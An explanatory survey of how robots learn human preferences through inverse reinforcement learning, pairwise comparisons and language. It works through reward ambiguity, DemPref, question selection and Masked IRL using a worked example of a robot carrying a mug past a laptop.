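# Teaching robots preferences through demonstration, language and comparison

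## What does a robot learn from a guided demonstration, and what stays ambiguous?

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers how a person wants a task done. It can learn this from a demonstration, a choice between two motions, or a sentence such as "keep away from my laptop". The robot uses this evidence to build a reward function, which scores motions by how well they match what the person wants, and then looks for motions that score highly. An engineer could instead write the reward function by hand, but this easily goes wrong. For example, an instruction to move the coffee to the desk leaves out that the mug should stay upright and that most people do not want hot coffee carried over their keyboard.

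Inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a known reward to behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer people's utility functions from their decisions. They also credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so even someone who knew the demonstrator's optimal behaviour perfectly could not tell which one produced it.

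### From a guided motion to a reward

In a kinesthetic demonstration, a person takes hold of the robot's arm and moves it through the task. The robot records a trajectory, written τ, which is the sequence of states and actions in the motion. Raw trajectories are large. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a seven-joint arm carrying a coffee cup across a table. Each trajectory has 21 waypoints, and each waypoint has 109 numbers for the joint angles and for the positions and rotations of joints and objects, which makes 2,289 numbers in total. People don't have preferences about these individual numbers, so the researchers describe a motion by its features, written φ, which are measurable aspects that a person may care about. They use four features: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table,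 and how upright the cup is.

The usual reward function is a weighted sum of such features:

R(τ) = θ·φ(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ)

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature values, summed over the states of the motion, and θ is the list of reward weights. If distance to the laptop has a weight of 2 and distance to the person has a weight of 1, an extra centimetre from the laptop adds twice as much reward as an extra centimetre from the person. A negative weight on either distance means that the person wants the mug close to that object or to themselves. Abbeel and Ng adopted this linear form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks like driving, where people can show how they trade speed against safety but would struggle to write the trade-off down. The linear form also keeps the learning problem small. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of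 Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the robot already has the features and only has to find the weights, because data from people who handle physical robots are expensive.

To get from a demonstration back to θ, the robot also needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their reward. The most common one in this literature is the Boltzmann-rational model. In words: people tend to pick good motions, they sometimes pick worse ones, and the worse a motion is the less often they pick it. As a formula:

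P(τ | θ) = exp(β θ·φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β θ·φ(τ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all motions τ′ the person could have shown. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstration follows the person's true reward. At β = 0, every motion is equally likely, so the robot can learn nothing about the reward from a demonstration. When β is large, the person almost always shows the best motion.

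A robot that holds a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate θ, can now apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's probability by P(τ | θ) and rescaling so that the total is one. Bıyık and colleagues' method, DemPref, starts this way and treats several demonstrations as independent. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the single reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. When many candidates fit the demonstrations equally well, a belief stays spread over them, while a search for the best fit returns only one, with no indication that others fit as well.

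AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard behavioural models, including Boltzmann rationality, and notes that all of them essentially assume noisily optimal behaviour and that this assumption will be wrong in most situations.

A guided demonstration is a less accurate record of what a person wants when the arm has many joints. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a mug in space, but the arms in these studies have seven joints, so a person who has put the mug in the right place still has to position the arm's elbow. Bıyık and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason to look beyond demonstrations. People may also make mistakes when they have to keep the mug level, avoid the objects on the table and watch the distance to the laptop, all in one movement. Merker and colleagues had twelve people guide a Franka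 arm by hand for roughly fifteen seconds at a time, and one participant liked having a single thing to focus on instead of "trying to do several things at once". People's habits can also differ from what they want a robot to do. Basu and colleagues (2017), whom Bıyık and colleagues cite, suggest that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, so a faithful copy of their driving would still be the wrong behaviour.

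### A mug, a laptop and a person

All of this can be worked out by hand in a small example, where a robot arm has to carry a mug past a laptop and a person. The first feature is 1 if the mug keeps its distance from the laptop and 0 if it passes close by. The second is the same for the person. The robot considers three candidate weightings: under A only the laptop matters, under B only the person matters, and under C both matter equally. Each starts with probability 1/3, and β is 2.

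The laptop and the person happen to be on the same side of the table, so the arm has two possible paths. The direct path passes close to both and has features (0, 0), while the wide path avoids both and has features (1, 1). The demonstrator guides the arm along the wide path.

| Candidate | Weights θ | Reward, direct path | Reward, wide path | Probability of the wide path | Belief before | Belief after |
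|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: laptop only | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B: person only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C: both | (½, ½) | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Boltzmann formula gives the wide path a probability of e² / (e⁰ + e²) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 under each of the three candidates, A, B and C. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies every belief by the same number, and rescaling returns the beliefs to their original values. More demonstrations along the wide path would not change them. A sloppy demonstration along the direct path would also leave them unchanged, because its probability is 0.12 under all three candidates.

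In a looser sense, the robot has learned that at least one of the objects probably matters. A fourth candidate, under which neither object matters, would have given the wide path a probability of only 0.5 and would have become less likely after the demonstration. But the demonstration doesn't show which of the two objects the person had in mind, and that will matter later.

Reward ambiguity means that several reward functions explain the available evidence equally well. It has at least four sources, which call for different remedies.

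### Rewards that differ but produce the same behaviour

Many different reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the extreme case, the reward is the same everywhere, so every action is optimal and any behaviour fits. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the fitting reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it adds no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

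Two transformations account for much of the degeneracy. One is scaling: multiply every reward by the same positive number and the best motion stays the best. The other is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for arriving in a state and a matching charge for leaving it:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the state that follows. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies rewards once for each step into the future, and Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. Over a whole motion, the Φ term added at each step cancels the one subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The total rewards of all motions from the same start therefore shift by the same constant, so their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged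 in every environment.

Cao and colleagues calculate how much of the reward remains ambiguous when a demonstrator randomises a little, choosing better actions more often. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the demonstrator's behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. With 100 states and 4 actions, 100 out of 400 remain free, however long one watches.

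Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, carried this through for many kinds of evidence. For each, they asked which changes to the reward function would go unnoticed even with unlimited data:

- Optimal behaviour cannot detect any change that keeps the same actions best in each state.
- Boltzmann-rational behaviour, with β known, still cannot detect shaping, nor a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of one action that keeps the average the same. It can detect scaling.
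- Noisy comparisons between fragments of motions, under the same Boltzmann assumption, determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment.
- Noisy comparisons between whole motions leave some shaping undetected, along with the rewards of steps that no motion can reach.
- Noise-free comparisons are more ambiguous than noisy ones, and never reveal the scale.

Noise in a person's choices can help a robot learn their preferences. If the person errs in predictable proportions, how often they err shows how close two options are in value, whereas a perfect chooser only ever shows which is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair of motions many times. A robot that asks a person twenty questions gets far fewer repetitions than this requires.

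They also proved that two sources of evidence, if each can detect something the other cannot, leave strictly less ambiguity together than either leaves alone. This is a formal argument for combining sources, but they caution that within a single fixed environment, most sources seem to miss much the same things. Evidence from several environments is more promising. Cao and colleagues showed that the behaviour of two demonstrators with the same reward, acting under sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, identifies the reward up to an added constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) expressed "sufficiently different" as a checkable condition on the rank of a matrix. They also found that no number of demonstrators can resolve the ambiguity when part of the state evolves independently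 of the actions and everything else, as the weather does.

Most of this ambiguity matters less for a robot arm with a handful of given features. A shaped reward contains a term that four named features can rarely reproduce, so a reward that is linear in those features usually excludes it. Rolland and colleagues make the general point that a reward is easier to identify when the set of features is smaller. The scale of the weights is still ambiguous. The weights (2, 0) with β = 1 and the weights (1, 0) with β = 2 give the same probabilities, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish them. In practice, researchers fix the size of the weights by convention, which does no harm as long as the robot only needs to rank motions.

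### Features that vary together

The mug example suffers from something more mundane: in the training scene, distance to the laptop and distance to the person always change together. The Boltzmann formula shows why that is fatal. Divide the probability of one motion by that of another and the denominator drops out:

P(τ | θ) / P(τ′ | θ) = exp(β θ·(φ(τ) − φ(τ′)))

Demonstrations therefore carry information only about differences in features between motions that the scene allows. The mug scene has one such difference, (1, 1), and θ·(1, 1) is θ₁ + θ₂, so the robot can learn only the sum of the two weights. In A, B and C, the two weights sum to 1. The weights (3, −2) also sum to 1 and give the wide path the same probability, 0.88, but they describe someone who very much wants the mug away from the laptop and would like it to pass close to the person.

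Hwang and colleagues open with almost the same example, in which a robot sees one demonstration with a mug and could infer that it should stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or simply move in curves. In their simulation, a person can seek, avoid or ignore each of five features, which makes 242 different preferences, and a single motion is consistent with many of them. Reward models that work from the raw state, rather than from features chosen in advance, can fit the same motion in even more ways. With little data, they learn spurious correlations, such as the position of an object that happened to be in the same spot each time.

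More demonstrations help here only if the scenes differ. A single demonstration with the laptop on the left and the person on the right would favour A or B, but even a hundred in the original scene would not. Comparisons have the same limitation. If the robot asks the person to choose between the direct path and the wide one, the answer again depends on θ₁ + θ₂, so it doesn't help distinguish A from B. The comparison has to involve motions that affect the two features differently, whereas a person using language can name the laptop without any motion.

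### Features the demonstrator did not attend to

Suppose the scenes are varied enough. There is still the demonstrator who cares about a feature and was busy with something else. The ordinary Boltzmann model has no room for this, because its single β applies to everything the person does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)) = exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

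The attention βᵢ measures how reliably the demonstration follows the person's preference about feature i, and when βᵢ = 0 the demonstration does not follow that preference at all. Because βᵢ and the weight θᵢ enter the formula only as a product, the demonstrations constrain only βᵢθᵢ. If that product is zero, the person may not care about the feature (θᵢ = 0) or may not have attended to it (βᵢ = 0).

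Two demonstrators with different preferences can behave identically in a version of the mug scene where all four combinations of near and far are possible. One has the weights A, (1, 0), and attends to both features, with β = (2, 2). The other has the weights C, (½, ½), but attends only to the laptop, with β = (4, 0). For the first, the exponent is 2 × 1 × φ₁ + 2 × 0 × φ₂ = 2φ₁. For the second, it is 4 × ½ × φ₁ + 0 × ½ × φ₂, which is also 2φ₁. Both will take each of the two paths that avoid the laptop with probability 0.44, and each of the other two with probability 0.06. Their movements therefore don't reveal that the second demonstrator cares a good deal about how close the mug comes to the person, while the first doesn't care at all.

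With a single unknown β, the demonstrations determine the ratio of any two weights but not their common scale. With a separate unknown βᵢ for every feature, each weight has its own unknown scale, so the demonstrations no longer determine the ratios, even between features the person attended to. Since βᵢ cannot be negative, the robot can still tell whether the person wants more or less of a feature, but only if the person attended to it.

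More demonstrations do not resolve this ambiguity if the person keeps attending to the same things. In the study by Merker and colleagues, all participants heard the four goals beforehand, so whether they cared about them was not in doubt. The robot then asked for three further demonstrations without saying what it was unsure about. Adding these made the learned reward slightly worse on average, by 0.018 on a normalised scale. This is one study with twelve people, but the result is what the formula predicts, because more samples from the same distribution only estimate the same product more precisely. A further demonstration helps once the person's attention has shifted, because βᵢ changes while θᵢ stays the same. Asking directly whether a feature matters also helps, but the robot first has to know which feature to ask about. Wide variation in a feature across demonstrations may mean that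 the person overlooked it, though someone who does not care about the feature produces the same variation.

Merker and colleagues also describe poor training scenes as a case of low βᵢ, and mathematically the effect on the robot's estimate is similar. It still seems worth distinguishing poor scenes from a demonstrator's limited attention, because rearranging the table solves the problem of features that vary together but doesn't help when the demonstrator is watching the rim of the mug.

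### Features the robot does not represent

The demonstrator may have taken the wide path for a reason that φ does not include, such as a charging cable hanging across the direct path. This is worse than the ambiguity in the other cases, where the true reward function was among the candidates but the robot could not identify it. Here it is missing, so the robot divides its belief between A, B and C even though all three are wrong.

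More demonstrations can then make the problem worse. If the cable usually hangs near the laptop, distance to the laptop will predict the motions quite well, and a robot without a cable feature will grow more confident in A with every example. Comparisons have the same problem, because the robot interprets each answer through the features it has. A spoken remark about the cable would contain the right information, but the robot can use it only if it can turn the remark into a new feature. Methods for learning missing features exist because demonstrations, comparisons and language can't remove the problem while φ is fixed.

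There does not seem to be a neutral choice of the features φ. Rolland and colleagues show that fewer features are easier to identify, so giving the robot every feature anybody could think of makes the problem harder. Each additional feature adds another weight to determine and another chance of an accidental correlation. Hwang and colleagues note that features an engineer chooses badly can produce unsafe behaviour, while models that learn from the raw state need large numbers of demonstrations.

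### Why a reward that fits can fail in a new scene

In the scene where the demonstrations took place, much of this ambiguity is harmless. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is possible because the reward is linear in the features. If the robot's motion has the same feature values as the demonstrator's, both motions get the same reward θ·φ under any θ, including the true one. A robot that keeps carrying the mug along the wide path satisfies A, B and C without having to identify which is right. Skalse and colleagues state the general principle that ambiguity is not a problem if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

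New scenes break that condition. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that learns to merge from a few demonstrations among ordinary drivers, then meets an aggressive driver and causes an accident by matching what it saw. Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem to the same effect. For any true reward function and any change in how the environment responds to actions, a second reward function can fit the old environment exactly as well and yet give each affected action any average value at all in the new one. The proof needs rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to, so it does not apply directly to a robot whose reward depends only on a few fixed features of the current state.

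Such a robot can also fail in a simpler way. If the person moves to the other side of the table, the mug must pass either the laptop or the person. The available paths now have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the earlier path, with features (1, 1), is no longer possible. Candidate A favours the path past the person, and B favours the path past the laptop. Averaged over the robot's belief, the weights are (½, ½), so both paths score ½ and the robot has no basis for choosing between them. A robot that had settled on A because its search happened to stop there would not detect the tie. It would carry the hot mug past the person every time, even though its reward function fitted every demonstration as well as any other candidate did.

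## What do pairwise comparisons add to demonstrations?

A robot that can't decide whether to carry the mug past the laptop or past the person could show the person both paths and ask which is better. The person's answer is a pairwise comparison, and the usual model of how people answer is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂ | θ) = exp(β θ·φ(τ₁)) / (exp(β θ·φ(τ₁)) + exp(β θ·φ(τ₂)))

Comparisons use the same Boltzmann-rational model, but with two motions in the denominator instead of every motion the person could have shown. The robot picked both motions, so it knows exactly what the person was choosing between, whereas with a demonstration it has to guess which other motions the person could have made. Comparing motions also requires no skill at moving the arm. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*,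 add that people answer according to how they see the robot behave, so their own habits interfere less. For example, an aggressive driver can still pick the gentler of two manoeuvres.

In the mug example, the path past the person has features (1, 0), because it keeps away from the laptop, and the path past the laptop has features (0, 1). With β = 2 as before, the beliefs develop like this:

| Candidate | Probability of choosing the path past the person | Belief before | After that choice | After the same choice twice | After one choice each way |
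|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: laptop only | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| B: person only | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| C: both | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

A single answer nearly rules out B, which no number of demonstrations along the wide path could do. It doesn't change the probability of C, because someone who cares equally about both objects would pick each path half the time. The robot needs a second answer to change that probability, which rises if the two answers conflict and falls if they agree.

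### How much one answer can tell

A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it gives the robot at most one bit of information on average, and less if the person sometimes errs. In Hwang and colleagues' simulation, the person could have any of 242 preferences. Seven answers can distinguish at most 128 cases, so the robot would need at least eight comparisons, even if it asked perfect questions and the person never made a mistake. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration contains more information because it pairs every state along the way with an action, whereas a comparison only ranks one whole motion above another.

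One remedy is to offer a third answer. Bıyık and colleagues let the person answer "About Equal", and model this with a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. If Δ = β θ·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)) is the scaled difference in reward between the two motions, then:

P(τ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ))

P(τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(τ₁) · P(τ₂)

When δ = 0, the third answer, "about equal", has probability zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With δ = 1, the value used in their experiments, someone with weights C would call the two mug paths about equal 46% of the time, compared with 22% for someone with weights A or B. One such answer would raise the probability of C from 0.33 to 0.51.

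In simulations with 100 randomly generated users, adding the "About Equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. Part of the benefit came from the "About Equal" answers themselves, because when the researchers discarded them, the robot learned more slowly on three of the four tasks, with little difference on the fourth. The researchers didn't offer the option in their studies with people, so the evidence comes only from simulated users who follow the formula.

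A robot can learn more from other kinds of answers than from pairwise choices. Bıyık describes a slider that people use to show how much better one motion is than another, and proves that when answers contain no noise, the worst possible error is never larger with the slider than with plain choices between the same pairs. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, the robot learned as much from a ranking of three motions as from a choice of the best of five. Rankings also help when the answers come from several people who disagree, for instance about which shelf a banana belongs on, because pairwise choices alone can't always separate one group's preferences from another's.

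### DemPref, step by step

DemPref, which Palan and colleagues introduced and Bıyık and colleagues later revised, uses a few demonstrations to find roughly the right region of reward weights and comparisons to narrow it down:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations. The robot begins with a uniform belief over all lists of weights of length 1 or less, and multiplies the probability of each candidate θ by exp(β_D θ·φ(τ)) for every demonstration τ.
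2. The robot looks for two motions whose comparison would be most useful given its current belief.
3. The person watches both motions and picks the better one.
4. The robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the Bradley-Terry probability of that answer, rescales, and goes back to step 2 until further questions aren't worth the person's time.

Demonstrations have their own rationality coefficient, β_D, which the researchers set to 0.02 in most simulations. The coefficient for comparisons is effectively 1, so a given difference in reward counts one-fiftieth as much in a demonstration as in an answer to a comparison.

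Step 1 leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on θ. The robot therefore favours weights that resemble the demonstration's feature values, regardless of which other motions the person could have shown. The omission makes no difference in the mug example, where the wide path multiplies A, B and C by the same number with or without the denominator, but in general the result differs from exact Bayes' rule.

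Step 2 is the difficult one because planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. The robot therefore looks only one question ahead. It still needs a rule for comparing questions, and the two versions of DemPref use different rules.

### Choosing which two motions to show

Palan and colleagues adopted a rule called volume removal to choose which pair of motions to ask about. When the robot multiplies its beliefs by the probability of an answer, the beliefs sum to less than one until the robot rescales them. Volume removal selects the pair with the largest expected drop in that sum.

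Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical motions satisfy this rule perfectly. Suppose the robot predicts that the person will pick the first motion with probability p. If they do, the total falls from 1 to p, a drop of 1 − p. If they pick the second motion, the drop is p. The expected drop is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p = ½. With two copies of the same motion, p is ½ whatever the person wants, so the pair gets the highest possible score even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. Almost identical motions have the same problem, so it can arise even if an optimiser doesn't choose two exact copies. The researchers give the example of a car that is learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, and asks whether the person would prefer 24.9 or 25.1.

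They replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about θ:

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew θ, and it is high when the person finds the two motions hard to tell apart. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. Applied to the mug example before any comparison, the two rules score three possible questions as follows:

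| Question | Volume removal | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide path or an identical wide path | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Direct path or wide path | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Path past the person or path past the laptop | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Volume removal can't distinguish the useful question in the last row from the uninformative one in the first. Information gain can, and it also gives zero to the question comparing the direct and wide paths, where the answer depends only on the sum of the two weights. Even the best question yields only about a third of a bit, because answers can be mistaken under A and B, and both answers are equally likely under C. Adding an "About Equal" option with δ = 1 would raise the yield to 0.39 bits.

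Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people as well as on simulated users. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch arm. Each participant saw 15 questions from each rule for every task, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < .005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with information gain, though the difference was significant only for the car and the tossing robot. On those two tasks, they then watched one motion based on each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain. The participants had ranked the features in plain language beforehand to keep their answers consistent, so people who hadn't thought about their preferences might find even the information-gain questions harder.

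Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), whom Bıyık and colleagues cite, point out that easy questions can also mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't learned something that it has.

### What one demonstration was worth in simulation

To find out how many comparisons a demonstration can replace, Palan and colleagues ran DemPref on a driving task (Driver), a spacecraft landing task (Lunar Lander) and a simulated Fetch arm that has to reach a goal while staying low and away from a box. A program with known reward weights simulated the person. The robot received zero, one or three demonstrations and then asked questions chosen by volume removal, with eight runs per condition. The researchers measured how closely the weights in the robot's belief matched the true weights in direction.

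| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 comparisons. The advantage appeared on all three tasks, but the figures of 30 and 35 are a little puzzling because the researchers describe runs of 25 queries and don't explain how they got beyond that.

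More demonstrations did not always help. On Fetch, three did worse than one, although still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to demonstration quality, because good demonstrations are harder to give on Fetch and several poor ones make the robot confident in the wrong region. But an optimiser working from the true reward produced these demonstrations, so any lack of quality came from the optimiser, not from human error. The missing denominator in step 1 may also have contributed. Without it, three demonstrations pull the belief towards their own feature values three times as strongly as one does, even if all three are perfect.

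In iterated correction, an optional extension of DemPref, the person ranks two new motions together with their own demonstration. Whichever they rank first takes the demonstration's place in the next question, so at least one option is always reasonable. This helped most when the first demonstration was poor. On Driver, ten such questions after a poor demonstration achieved more than 25 ordinary questions did.

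### What happened with people

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real Fetch arm to reach a goal without hitting a block and while staying close to the table. They trained it in two ways, using either Bayesian IRL, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone, with five demonstrations, or DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had picked these amounts so that both methods would learn about equally well from a simulated user. The study was therefore partly a test of what changes when real people give the demonstrations. The researchers tested the learned rewards in rearranged scenes.

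Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better than the robot trained by IRL, and more of them would choose DemPref for a similar task (p = .0201 for both). In many cases, the IRL robot didn't reach for the goal, because its reward function put too much weight on avoiding the block. This extra weight had done no harm in the training scene, but in one test scene the block stood closer to the robot, and the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Reward ambiguity makes this kind of failure likely, and it affected DemPref much less.

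The participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = .297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for 15 questions, and several people complained about the wait. One also had trouble understanding the comparison questions. The study used volume removal, and information gain might have made the questions easier to understand. However, neither group of researchers compared the improved version of DemPref with IRL on people.

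The comparison is also limited evidence about kinesthetic demonstrations, because participants steered the gripper with a keyboard, and many struggled. Guiding the arm by hand might produce better demonstrations and so narrow DemPref's lead, although a seven-joint arm is not easy to guide by hand either. The safest conclusion is that pairwise comparisons help when demonstrations are poor.

### Why comparisons can tell more in total but less each

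The DemPref results rest on the idea that one demonstration gives the robot more information than one comparison. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that comparisons constrain the reward strictly more than demonstrations do, which seems to contradict that idea. Their field, machine teaching, is the study of how a teacher who already knows the right answer should choose examples for a learner.

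The proof assumes that the teacher never errs and can give unlimited feedback. Each piece of feedback becomes one or more inequalities of the form θ·(φ(better motion) − φ(worse motion)) ≥ 0, and the robot keeps every weight vector θ that satisfies them all. A demonstration shows that the best motion from some starting state beats all others from that state. Comparisons can reproduce these inequalities one at a time, so they rule out every weight vector that demonstrations do. They can also rank two suboptimal motions, which a perfect demonstration never does. If at least one such ranking doesn't already follow from the demonstrations, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of weight vectors than demonstrations do.

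The mug example shows how this fits with DemPref. Suppose all four combinations of near and far are possible, and a person with the weights (2, 1) never makes a mistake. They demonstrate the path that avoids both objects. This path is the best of the four only if neither weight is negative, which leaves a quarter of the possible directions for the weights. A single comparison with no earlier evidence would leave half, so the robot learns more from the demonstration. But repeating the demonstration adds nothing, because the best path is always the same. The person can then say that they would rather avoid only the laptop than only the person, which shows that θ₁ is at least as large as θ₂ and cuts the quarter to an eighth.

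Larian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback at random in a small grid world. Demonstrations left the smallest set of weights at every amount of feedback, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces onwards. Comparisons never overtook demonstrations in this range, although the researchers describe the result as a partial crossover. Drawing comparisons at random also put them at a disadvantage relative to DemPref, which chooses its questions. In a second environment, where an agent must avoid lava, many random comparisons were uninformative because the two motions rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

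A second proposition makes the same claim about corrections, in which a person turns the robot's motion into a better one. The corrected motion starts from the same state as the original, but the teacher can compare any two motions, including ones that start from different states. The proof depends on this difference. If all motions start from the same pose, every possible comparison is also a possible correction, and comparisons lose their advantage.

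Neither proposition accounts for the person's mistakes, which can either mislead the robot or inform it. Unlike a perfect teacher, someone controlling the robot with a keyboard can give misleading demonstrations, so comparisons have a practical advantage that the proof doesn't cover. But Skalse and colleagues showed that the pattern of a person's errors also reveals how close two motions are in value, which error-free answers don't. In the mug example, the robot couldn't tell the weights (2, 1) from (3, 1) even after unlimited error-free comparisons between the four paths.

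Unlimited feedback also can't make up for a scene that lacks the right motions, such as the original mug scene with its two paths. Larian and colleagues prove this in general: if all the motions in an environment have the same value along some direction in feature space, nothing the teacher does there can determine the weights in that direction. Even where the motions vary, a choice between two that differ in several features doesn't show which difference the person based it on.

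## How can language settle what a demonstration leaves open?

A person guiding the arm along the wide path can also say "keep away from my laptop". The remark identifies distance from the laptop as the feature that matters, even if other features change along with it. People do talk like this when asked to. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Ajaykumar and Huang, 2023), 11 people spoke aloud while guiding a robot arm by hand through six tasks, such as stacking, pouring and inserting objects. They described where the gripper should be relative to objects, how carefully it should move and what it should not hit. One brought the robot up slowly "to avoid colliding with the cardboard boxes". Participants also explained their movements and admitted mistakes ("Oop, bad grip"). A robot could use these admissions to work out which parts of a demonstration to ignore.

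The study was preliminary, and no robot learned from the speech. The researchers had told people to narrate, so the study doesn't show how much people would say unprompted. Many remarks described the step in progress, such as closing the gripper, rather than a lasting preference about how the robot should do the task.

Hwang and colleagues propose using demonstrations to show the robot how to act and language to tell it what matters. In the mug example, demonstrations in the original scene can show that θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, but not how to split the total between the laptop and the person. Suppose the person adds the word "laptop", and the robot takes this to mean that nothing else matters. Then θ₂ = 0, so θ₁ = 1, which is candidate A. The person never said whether the mug should be near the laptop or far from it, but the demonstration settles that, because a weight of −1 would have favoured the direct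 path.

The person mentioned only the laptop, so concluding that only the laptop matters is an assumption. It is harmless if the person doesn't care how close the mug comes to them, but it rules out C, which the demonstration supports just as well as A.

### Masked IRL

Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, builds this assumption into the training of a neural network. The network receives 19 numbers describing the state: the position and rotation of the gripper, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. It also receives the instruction, written ℓ, and it outputs a reward r(s | ℓ) for each state s. One network serves many preferences, so it can use what it learned from one instruction when it meets another. But it works from the raw state, so with few demonstrations it can easily learn spurious correlations. Training therefore has three parts:

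1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers. It returns a mask m, with a 1 for every number the instruction concerns and a 0 for the rest. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop.
2. The training program adds random noise to one number at a time and measures how much the reward changes. Changes count as a penalty only where the mask is 0.
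3. The network learns to make the demonstrations probable while keeping this penalty small.

As formulas:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

total loss = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with noise between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. L_IRL is the usual loss for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, −Σ log P(τ | ℓ), and λ is the weight on the penalty.

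"Stay close to the laptop" and "stay away from the laptop" should produce the same mask, so the network has to learn from the demonstrations what each instruction means for the reward.

### Why a penalty survives a wrong mask

A simpler approach would be to set every masked number to zero before the network receives it. This works well if the mask is right. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network can't learn to avoid the laptop, however many demonstrations it gets. With a penalty instead, the network can still learn this, though with more difficulty.

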